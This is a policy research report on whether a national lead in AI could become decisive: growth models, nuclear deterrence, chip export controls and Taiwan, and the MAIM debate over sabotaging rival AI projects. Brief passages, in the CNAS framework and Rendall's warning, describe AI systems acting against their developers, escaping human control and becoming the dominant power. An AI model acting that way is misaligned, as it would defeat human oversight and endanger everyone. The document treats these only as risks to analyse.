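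Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, argues that growth could be even faster than in this example. If AI and robots can do all work, an economy can use its output to build more of them, which produces more output, so its growth rate keeps rising. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one. But smaller economies could form a bloc by trading with each other and outgrow the leader. Davidson concludes that a country or alliance would need more than half of world output to be sure of pulling away. He thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI, and that the United States and its allies together already exceed it.

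The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. AI systems might then teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and the robots would belong to Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block its own companies' profitable sales. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

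In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modelled how an early lead in AI might reinforce itself. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use helps developers improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more chips and data centres. He ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The gap closed in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years, which requires growth about 26 percentage points faster every year.

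These shares depend on the range of values that Sytsma chose for each assumption, so they are not probabilities. One setting determines whether a lead in AI quality widens by itself, as in an intelligence explosion, and the lead does so across five eighths of the range he used for that setting. The lead widened by itself in 96 per cent of the simulations that ended in a hundredfold gap. When it did not, only about one simulation in twenty ended with such a gap. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that its developers keep it under control. His model therefore gives good reason to think that self-accelerating AI research would lead to economic dominance, but it is not evidence that such acceleration will happen.

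Even economic dominance might not give a state the power to conquer others. A paper on international security from OpenAI argues that long-run economic shifts and general technologies, such as the telegraph, have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. Fearon, whose model of preventive war is used throughout this report, doubts that this is still true of the power to conquer. In his chapter of RAND's 2025 collection on the AGI race, he points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population 7 per cent the size of America's. Before 1945 such a country would have been helpless against a great power unless it had a strong ally. North Korea's nuclear weapons now protect it from invasion, however fast its enemies' economies grow.

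### New weapons

The Gulf War is Aschenbrenner's main example of what better weapons can do. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors, aircraft and other equipment. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would be about as large as the coalition's was.

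Like the Spanish conquest of Mexico, the Gulf War seems not to have been won by technology alone. Coalition aircraft had bombed the Iraqi army for more than five weeks before the ground attack. Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military affairs, argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that better weapons were so effective because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as digging poor defensive positions. American marines with much older tanks also suffered few losses. The coalition had no plan to occupy Iraq, so Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, which makes it a poor stand-in for China or the United States.

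The coalition had spent years building its weapons and training people to use them, whereas a country with superintelligence might have only designs at first. Fearon argues that carrying out even a brilliant plan for drone swarms would require factories, budgets and thousands of small decisions about which people disagree. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, expects armed forces and large economies to need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would soon build the factories too. That might shorten the delay, but the first robots would still have to come from factories that people had built.

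Cyberattack is the most plausible exception, because a country can use new software as soon as it works. Fearon accepts that a country could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least briefly, if it could disable an enemy's command systems while keeping its own secure. If both sides could break into each other's systems, he expects the opposite effect, because neither could be sure its own weapons would work. He also thinks better sensors and targeting would mostly help defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground.

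### The defeat of nuclear forces

A country with a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, can destroy an enemy's cities even after losing every other battle. It usually hides some of its missiles on submarines or on trucks that move between concealed sites. An attacker could prevent retaliation only by finding and destroying these forces or shooting down whatever they launched.

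Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make both possible. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 as a sign of what missile defence can do. Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 weapons, but most of the weapons were slow drones and cruise missiles. When Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles that October, dozens got through.

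Even a 99 per cent chance of destroying each nuclear missile may not be enough for an attacker. If a country has 100 missiles, the chance that at least one survives such a strike is 63 per cent. If a missile defence then stops 99 per cent of the survivors, the chance that any missile reaches its target falls to about 1 per cent. If the strike and the defence each work only 90 per cent of the time, that chance is 63 per cent. Combining a first strike with missile defence is therefore far more dangerous than either alone, but both have to be nearly perfect to prevent retaliation. The calculation favours the attacker because it treats each missile separately, when a single undetected submarine could launch a dozen or more.

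Fearon argues that a threatened country could restore its deterrent in many ways. It could disconnect its command networks from outside systems, add decoys, keep bombers in the air or use missiles that change course unpredictably. It could move missile submarines to large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where no enemy could hunt them. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a country could smuggle bombs into enemy cities in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. The attacker would need thousands of steps to work the first time without a full rehearsal. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could confidently estimate the chances of success, because it would have no real tests to learn from.

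He admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. But he argues that if writers may assume any power the laws of physics allow, they can invent a threat to defeat any defence, and no useful discussion of policy is possible.

Fearon's case is strong because the attacker has to succeed almost completely, while the defender needs only a few weapons to survive. It is weaker on timing, because although a government can add decoys or disperse its trucks in weeks, new submarines take years, and a rival that gained its lead within months might have it before they were ready. Some of the countermeasures would also be dangerous, especially hiding bombs in foreign cities. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally can take little reassurance from his argument, since a state that led in AI could probably impose terms on many of them.

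Superior technology would gain a state much less against a nuclear power. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake.

### The CNAS framework

CNAS offers a broader account of how AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. It assumes that AGI is possible and identifies five ways in which it could shift power:

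- faster growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes
- political effects at home and abroad

Some of these could weaken the country that gets AGI first. A government that lost control of its AI systems would have no lead to use. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself become the dominant power. Political effects could also weaken the leader, so CNAS recommends programmes to cushion American society against the disruption.

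CNAS then divides the future into four phases. In the first, both countries pursue AGI; in the second, one is on the verge of it; in the third, only that country has it; and in the fourth, both do. Most writing on decisive advantage concerns the third phase. CNAS argues that a country in that position would still have to turn its technology into wealth, power and influence, and that AGI would have to do useful tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. It also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a country in second place could still catch up.

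The framework is more useful for organising the question than for answering it. CNAS describes its analysis as informed speculation, and concedes that the phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody knows when AGI has arrived. How much power a country could gain in the third phase depends mainly on how long that phase lasts.

### How long leads in AI last

Leads in AI have been much shorter than Britain's with the dreadnought or America's with the atomic bomb. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that open models, which anyone can download, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article from 2026, puts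 the gap between the United States and China at two or three months, but gives no method.

If AI progress stayed at its present pace, a seven-month head start would be far too short for a state to gain a decisive lead through faster economic growth. In the earlier example, the leader's share of world output would rise from 25 per cent to less than 28 per cent before its rivals began to grow as fast.

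These figures could mislead in either direction. They compare models that the public can use, and a company may keep a better one to itself for months. Chinese developers have also learned from what American companies publish and sell. Davidson notes that selling access to an AI lets rivals train their own models on its answers. If American companies stopped selling their best systems, the gap might grow. But a spy who copied a finished model could close it overnight. Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could easily do this.

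A stolen model still needs chips to run on, and the American lead in chips is larger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing performance in AI chip clusters, and China 15 per cent. With five times the computing power, the United States could run about five times as many copies of the same system. A chip lead also takes years to close because it depends on factories.

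But China has strengths that would help it put AI to use. It installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries together, according to The Cipher Brief. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are also competing on other measures of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, learn from them, and then apply the technology faster.

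### Whether AI research will accelerate itself

A seven-month lead could become decisive if AI progress sped up enough, because the same delay would then mean a larger gap in ability. Sytsma uses an estimate that software improvements have doubled what developers can get from the same chips about every six months. At that pace, the leader's software is about 2.2 times as efficient as that of a rival seven months behind. The same research suggests that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast. If it became four times as fast and the rival stayed seven months behind, the leader's software would be about 25 times as efficient.

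Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates until it reaches some limit. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer. Published estimates of r for different kinds of software fall on both sides of 1.

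The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that the hardest problems will slow such a process, because researchers in many fields have needed ever more effort to keep progress steady. AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and more efficient software does not produce more chips. Many specialists are less sceptical. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI being able to outperform people at most tasks.

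Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible, because AI coding agents now do a crucial part of the engineering at AI companies. But this is weak evidence that self-improvement can sustain itself. Writing code is only one part of research, and the companies have also greatly increased their spending on chips, so it is hard to tell how much of their progress comes from AI. A clearer test would be whether progress kept speeding up while the number of chips and researchers stayed the same.

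### Signs that a lead was becoming decisive

The three routes and the evidence on AI leads suggest several things to watch.

| What to watch | If the lead is becoming decisive | If the lead is likely to close |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before rivals match a new system | grows, even for rivals with plenty of chips | stays at a few months or shrinks |
| Pace of AI research | speeds up without more chips or staff | slows when spending slows |
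| Economic growth | leader grows much faster than its rivals for several years | rivals' growth soon rises too |
| Spread of the technology | leader withholds its best systems and rivals cannot copy them | companies sell it abroad, or spies steal it |
| Nuclear forces | leader can keep track of submarines and mobile launchers despite countermeasures | decoys and dispersal hide them again |

None of these would be enough alone. For example, rivals might fall behind because they lacked chips, then catch up once they had built more factories. A growing delay together with faster research on the same number of chips would be much stronger evidence. Success in tracking submarines and mobile launchers would matter most for the nuclear powers, but a government that achieved it would try to keep it secret.

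Outsiders may also struggle to see the early stages. Il Quotidiano del Sud reports CNAS's view that AI is in many ways harder to monitor than a nuclear programme, because chips, data centres, software and skilled staff all have civilian uses. Economic growth is easier to observe, but by the time outsiders noticed it, they would have little time to respond. In the example above, the leader would have half of world output in less than five years.

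Late warnings would be a serious problem if AI research had begun to accelerate itself, which is known as an intelligence explosion. Sytsma simulated a follower that waits until the leader's income is five times its own, then tries to restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its research. In simulations that would otherwise have ended in a hundredfold gap, medium-strength measures prevented that outcome 67.5 per cent of the time without an intelligence explosion, but only 6 per cent of the time with one.

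## Advanced chips and the risk of war over Taiwan, 2020 to 2026

The American lead in AI chips may last longer than the lead in AI models, but it depends on factories in Taiwan. Taiwan governs itself, but China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons without promising to defend it. A war there could cut off most of the new chips that American AI companies need. Some writers fear that American limits on chip sales to China make such a war more likely.

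### The factories

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips and pay others to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes over 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Semafor. American AI companies depend on other Taiwanese firms too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* counts 150 Taiwanese suppliers for Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin.

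Chipmakers name each generation of chip technology after a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means faster chips with more tightly packed parts. TSMC makes 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan. Its first factory in Arizona has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, and its second should make 3-nanometre chips in 2027, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install*. Michigan Public (2025) reports that TSMC plans a total of six factories in Arizona. In Japan, TSMC makes older types of chip and plans a 3-nanometre line costing about 17 billion dollars, according to TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026).

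President Trump expects the United States to have half of the world's chip manufacturing by 2029, but this looks unlikely. Advanced chips take more than 1,000 production steps, and a new factory can take up to a year to get its production lines working after the machines arrive. Taiwan also requires TSMC's foreign factories to stay two generations behind its factories in Taiwan, according to MEXC's *Apa arti kesepakatan AS-Taiwan bagi 'perisai silikon' pulau tersebut*, an Indonesian version of a CNBC report. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* reports that TSMC plans to make about 30 per cent of its 2-nanometre and newer chips in Arizona, which would leave most of them in Taiwan.

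China's best factories were making 7-nanometre chips by 2023 and had begun to approach 5 nanometres by the end of 2025. They lack extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these, and it has never been allowed to sell one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet produced a working chip.

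### American export controls

In 2020 the United States stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, by restricting factories that used American equipment. In October 2022 it barred sales to China of the best AI chips and of the machines for making them. Nvidia responded with versions that exchanged data slowly enough to stay within the limits. The United States banned those in October 2023, and in December 2024 it restricted the fast memory that AI chips need.

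In 2025, the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them. That December, Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev, 2026) cites a New York Times report that these chips travel from Taiwan to China through the United States so that the US government can collect its share as a tariff.

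On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its export rules again, because Chinese companies were using American chips in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. China threatened countermeasures. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

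### How chips could affect a decision to attack

A simple calculation shows how chips could make an attack more or less attractive. Suppose China values control of Taiwan at B and has a chance p of winning a war. The war costs it C, apart from any effect on chips. It also loses v, the value of the chips it buys from Taiwan in peacetime, whether it wins or not. If it wins, it has a chance q of capturing the factories in working order, which would be worth g. Attacking is then better than keeping the peace if

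**pB + pqg > C + v.**

The table uses invented numbers, with p = 0.6 and g = 20.

| Situation | B | C | v | q | Gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China buys freely and might capture the factories | 100 | 60 | 10 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Export controls reduce what it can buy | 100 | 60 | 2 | 0.5 | +4 |
| Controls remain, but the factories would be useless | 100 | 60 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| War costs twice as much | 100 | 120 | 2 | 0.5 | −56 |
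| China values Taiwan twice as highly | 200 | 60 | 10 | 0 | +50 |

In the first three rows, chips determine whether China attacks, but only because China's other gains and losses almost balance. In the last two rows, chips make no difference. The disagreement over chips and Taiwan is largely about which of these situations is closer to reality.

### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in 2000. He compared Taiwan's chips to Kuwait's oil, which mattered so much to the United States that it went to war in 1991 to protect the supply. Proponents have since added that China also depends on the chips, so both powers would lose too much from a war to risk one.

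The long peace across the Taiwan Strait is weak evidence that Taiwan's chips deter China from invading. China did not invade between 1950 and 2000 either, when the chips mattered much less. China also buys a smaller share of them than the United States does. Michigan Public quotes TSMC as saying that 70 per cent of its revenue comes from American customers. Eric Chan of the US Air Force, in the Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC*, calls the silicon shield "unsound". He agrees that the Communist Party wants a strong technology industry, but argues that the party could survive without one, and that Xi Jinping has accepted large economic losses to strengthen the party's control. Chan thinks chips could still help against milder pressure. For example, Taiwan could quietly delay deliveries or investment when China sent ships and aircraft to harass it.

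The shield also depends on the United States being willing to fight for the factories. If it is, moving production to Arizona weakens the shield. FTV News quotes US congressman Seth Moulton as arguing that China might conclude the United States would no longer bother to defend Taiwan. But one analyst told CNBC that the shield would hold until the end of the decade, and that an attack now would cause a depression.

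But American dependence has not made American support certain. In May 2026, Trump called a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip" with China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump calls $14 billion Taiwan arms deal a 'negotiating chip' with China*. A government that feared losing Taiwan's chip factories might defend Taiwan, but it might also press Taiwan to make concessions to prevent an attack.

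### Why the factories would be hard to capture

Conquest would probably not give China working factories. TSMC relies on ASML for its EUV machines and on the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA for equipment that lays down thin films or finds tiny defects. These machines need spare parts, software updates and specialist maintenance. Its chemicals come from Japan and elsewhere. TSMC's finance chief told CNBC that the company sends hundreds of engineers back and forth between its Taiwanese sites when it introduces a new process. Many of them might flee or refuse to work. Taiwan also imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could cut the factories' power before Chinese troops reached them.

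Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, told legislators in October 2022 that even if China owned TSMC, "this golden hen will not be able to lay a golden egg," Taiwan News reported. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had also said that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Will Defend TSMC From US Bombing*.

McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, doubts that this would last. Chinese engineers have done more with older machines than many experts expected, and with time they might get some captured machines working or copy them. In the calculation above, q is probably close to zero for the first few years but could rise later. A government planning decades ahead might still see some value in the machines.

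### The proposal to disable them

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) argued that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so threats to defeat an invasion were losing credibility. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China aimed to take the island in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. McKinney and Harris therefore proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, perhaps with an automatic mechanism. Taiwan would also aim missiles at chip factories in China, and the United States would help evacuate TSMC's engineers. Washington would meanwhile reassure Beijing that it did not support Taiwanese independence.

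They cite Sweden, which threatened to destroy its own iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. Germany never invaded, but it was also buying the ore, which gave it a reason to leave the mines alone. Export controls, by contrast, reduce what China gains from leaving TSMC alone.

The Dutch East Indies are a less encouraging precedent. Dutch preparations to destroy the colony's oil installations did not deter Japan from invading. Dutch crews wrecked many of the installations in early 1942, but by 1943 Japanese engineers had restored output to about three quarters of its 1940 level. EUV machines would be much harder to replace than wells and pipes.

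The threat to destroy the factories is also hard to believe, because once an invasion was succeeding, carrying it out would no longer protect Taiwan and would ruin the livelihoods of people who had to stay. An automatic mechanism would solve this problem, but it might go off by mistake. It is also unclear how the threat would apply to a blockade, which could stop exports without a landing.

The idea was unpopular in Taiwan. SOAS China Institute's *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips* (2023) reports that the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab found 2,900 suspicious items from Chinese sources after the article appeared, many claiming that the United States would blow up TSMC. Moulton mentioned the idea at a conference in 2023 but said he was not recommending it. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that the armed forces would not tolerate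 the destruction of Taiwanese facilities, according to Digital Watch's *Taiwan’s Defense Minister pledges to provide defence to TSMC from US threats*.

Americans disagree about whether to destroy TSMC's factories to keep them from China. According to Tom's Hardware, Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's head of policy in 2025, had earlier said that destroying TSMC would be imperative if China tried to capture it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that the United States could make the factories useless by withholding equipment, and that talk of destroying them helps Chinese propaganda.

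A less destructive version may already exist. McKinney cites a Bloomberg report from May 2024 that ASML can shut down its EUV machines remotely. Disabling the machines would frighten Taiwanese people much less than blowing up the buildings, and the machines might be restarted if Taiwan survived. But only fifteen undersea cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and China might cut them before invading, which could prevent a remote shutdown.

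### Whether denying chips makes war more likely

McKinney also criticises export controls. The fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy in peacetime, the less it loses when a war stops the factories, so controls would lower v. They would also raise g if China then fails to build its own industry, because seizing Taiwan's may look like the only way to catch up.

In June 2022 Chen Wenling, a Chinese economist who had worked in the research office of China's cabinet, said publicly that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions as destructive as those on Russia. She was not speaking for the government, and there is no public evidence that Chinese leaders have adopted her view.

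The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering whether to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC. It takes this as a sign that Taiwan's chip factories are not why Beijing wants the island, since a government planning to seize them would be unlikely to cut off its own companies first. This is reasonable evidence about Beijing's motive, but it also supports part of McKinney's argument, because China would have less to lose in a war if its companies no longer depended on TSMC.

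China still has a lot to lose from a war over Taiwan. It imported more than 380 billion dollars' worth of chips from all countries in 2024, most of them ordinary chips that the export controls do not cover. Sales of the H200 slightly increase China's dependence on Taiwan, but they also give its AI companies more computing power.

Controls could also matter in another way. An attack that wrecked the factories would hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones, which already rely more on domestic chips. If China's leaders came to fear that American AI would soon be decisive, they might see value in destroying the factories even if they could not use them.

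### The comparison with Japan in 1941

Some writers fear that chip controls could push China towards war, as the American oil embargo helped push Japan in 1941. In both cases the United States restricted something its rival could not easily replace, partly to limit the rival's military power, and a weaker neighbour of the rival had a supply of it.

But armies use up oil, while the chips China already owns will keep working for years. The oil embargo therefore gave Japan a deadline, whereas chip controls slow China's progress without halting its economy or armed forces. Japan could also hope to repair damaged oil wells, which is much easier than restarting a chip factory without its foreign suppliers.

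China can also retaliate without fighting. In October 2025 it announced broad limits on exports of rare earths, metals that American factories and weapons makers need, and within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend some of their measures. Japan had no comparable way to pressure Washington. Japan's leaders also expected their navy to fall ever further behind. McKinney and Harris, by contrast, describe a military balance moving in China's favour, which gives China a reason to wait.

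The comparison would be closer if China began to lose badly in AI and its leaders thought the loss would be permanent. They would then face the large, lasting fall in power that leads to war in Fearon's model, even if their navy was still growing.

### What a war would cost

In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics put the first-year cost of a war over Taiwan at about 10 trillion dollars, or 10 per cent of world output. It estimated that output would fall by 40 per cent in Taiwan, almost 17 per cent in China and almost 7 per cent in the United States. A blockade without a war would reduce world output by about 5 per cent. TechSpot cites the former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy as saying that the loss of TSMC alone could cost the world economy 2 trillion dollars in a year. These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly companies could find other suppliers.

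A war would also kill many people. In 2022, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran 24 war games of a Chinese invasion set in 2026. China usually failed to conquer the island, but the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and about 3,200 troops in three weeks. The games left out the use of nuclear weapons, which would be the worst outcome.

In *Broken Nest*, a discussion of the proposal, Cliff (2022) notes that China's exports to the United States and Japan were worth more than $600 billion a year. He expects a war to end most of that trade, so he, like Chan, considers the extra loss from destroying chip factories relatively minor. But he still sees some value in the proposal, because anything that makes an attack more costly helps to deter one.

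Cliff also argues that no outsider can calculate how much China would sacrifice for Taiwan. The benefits of unification would be mostly symbolic, and Chinese leaders might accept almost any loss if they thought they were about to lose Taiwan permanently. In the calculation, this means B is very large and could rise suddenly after a political event such as a declaration of independence. The claim is hard to test, but it fits the fact that China wanted Taiwan decades before anyone made advanced chips there.

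If Cliff is right, chips would rarely decide whether China attacked, though they might affect when. McKinney replies that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years without invading, so its leaders evidently weigh the costs. Both can be right, since politics may explain why China would consider a war at all, and chips could still matter when the other costs and benefits were closely balanced.

### What the two governments say

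Americans talk about Taiwan's chips much more than Chinese leaders do. In 2024 Trump said China would hesitate to bombard Taiwan because "they don't want to lose all those chip plants". In May 2026 some of his advisers feared an attack within five years, before American factories could replace Taiwan's, according to *Trump advisers fear China may invade Taiwan in next 5 years* (The Indian Express). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said taking Taiwan by force would be "a terrible mistake". In June a senior American diplomat said advanced chips must stay in the hands of trusted partners, according to *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

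At their meeting in Beijing that May, Xi told Trump that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the latest chip restrictions. Xi said the United States should do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* notes that China's official account of the meeting did not mention AI chips.

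In public, the Chinese government treats Taiwan as a sovereignty issue and chips as a trade issue. This supports the view that political aims matter more to it than the chip factories, though a government that wanted the factories would have good reason not to say so.

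## Threats to sabotage or strike rival AI projects, 2025 to 2026

A war over Taiwan would slow AI development as a side effect, but a government could also attack a rival's AI projects directly. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* magazine for an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development, and wrote that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted that governments would sabotage dangerous projects even without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI.

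The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect rivals to sabotage its projects. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower dared attack because the other could destroy it in return.

### Why rivals might sabotage each other

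Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that if a state came close to superintelligence, other governments would have reason to stop the project whether or not that state could control its AI. The state may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control, and the AI may threaten every country if it doesn't. The state might try to reassure its rivals by promising not to use its power against them, but that promise would not prevent an accident.

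They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without humans. They imagine, for example, 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

They expect governments to start with quiet measures and go further only if those fail.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
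| Espionage | reading developers' messages, watching their facilities |
| Covert sabotage | stealing a model, making its training go wrong, causing chips to fail |
| Open cyberattack | disabling cooling or power, deleting code |
| Kinetic strike | hitting data centres or their power stations with missiles, bombs or drones |
| Wider hostilities | attacking many data centres, or threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

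Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic strikes are probably unnecessary, because AI companies are easy to spy on and hack. They also doubt that a government could protect a project by burying it. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

The cited precedents are Russell's proposals for dealing with the Soviet Union and American plans to attack China's nuclear programme, neither of which led to an attack.

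### Predicting sabotage and recommending it

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM already describes the position of the United States and China, and that they should preserve it. It recommends that governments tell each other how they would escalate, and develop better cyberattacks so that they need not use missiles. It also recommends that they build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. Inspections could help a rival tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complied with the rules, which would protect trade secrets.

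Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, criticize the proposal for blurring prediction and recommendation. Delaney separates them in a later review for IAPS. If the United States is in the lead, the prediction holds only under three conditions: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China is willing to attack to prevent this, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Judging the recommendation requires comparing it with the alternatives, which depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers make superintelligence safe, and how one feels about a future shared with China.

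The distinction matters because the two sides would prepare in opposite ways. Delaney notes that a government wanting MAIM to work would put its data centres in remote places and stop short of the strongest possible cybersecurity. One that wanted to win the race would harden them, spread its training across many sites and threaten severe retaliation. Someone could therefore accept that China would sabotage American AI and conclude that America should make sabotage as hard as possible.

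### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks most of them.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a government can see | missiles on their way | large data centres, but not easily what the AI inside can do |
| What triggers action | a nuclear attack | a judgement that a rival's project has become too dangerous |
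| What the threat destroys | the attacker's cities and forces | the AI project |
| Whether the target can rebuild | not for a very long time, if ever | probably within a few years |

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered the critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They say that MAIM was never meant to satisfy the conditions for MAD. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. They compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In their view, the prospect of losing the project is the deterrent, so the victim doesn't need to be able to identify the saboteur.

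This answers some of the seven points, but the comparison with Iran is not very encouraging. The United States bombed a country that could not strike American cities, and inspectors then lost track of its enriched uranium. A threat to destroy only a project is also much milder than a threat to destroy a country. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a government that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue.

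A small calculation shows how reliable sabotage would have to be. Suppose that success would bring a government a net gain of G, that failure would waste the project's cost, k, and that sabotage works with probability s. The government does better by going ahead if (1 − s)G > sk, so sabotage deters it only if

**s > G/(G + k).**

If the gain is ten times the cost, sabotage must work more than 91 per cent of the time. That falls to about 48 per cent if a sabotaged government also suffers other harm worth ten times the cost. The required success rate approaches 100 per cent as the gain grows, and both sides of this debate think the gain could be enormous.

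MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. MIRI doubts that sabotage could stop a rival from building superintelligence, so it expects MAIM to depend on punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. It considers punishment more likely than denial to lead to a wider war.

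Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival continues its project. The rival would have to spend money on protection that could have gone to research. If the threats were aimed at the most dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, they might also push the rival towards safer ones. A rival that refused all inspections and hardened its project would reveal its intentions. These benefits are real, but most of them would only slow a rival. A government that discovered a rival's hostile intentions in this way would still have to decide whether to attack.

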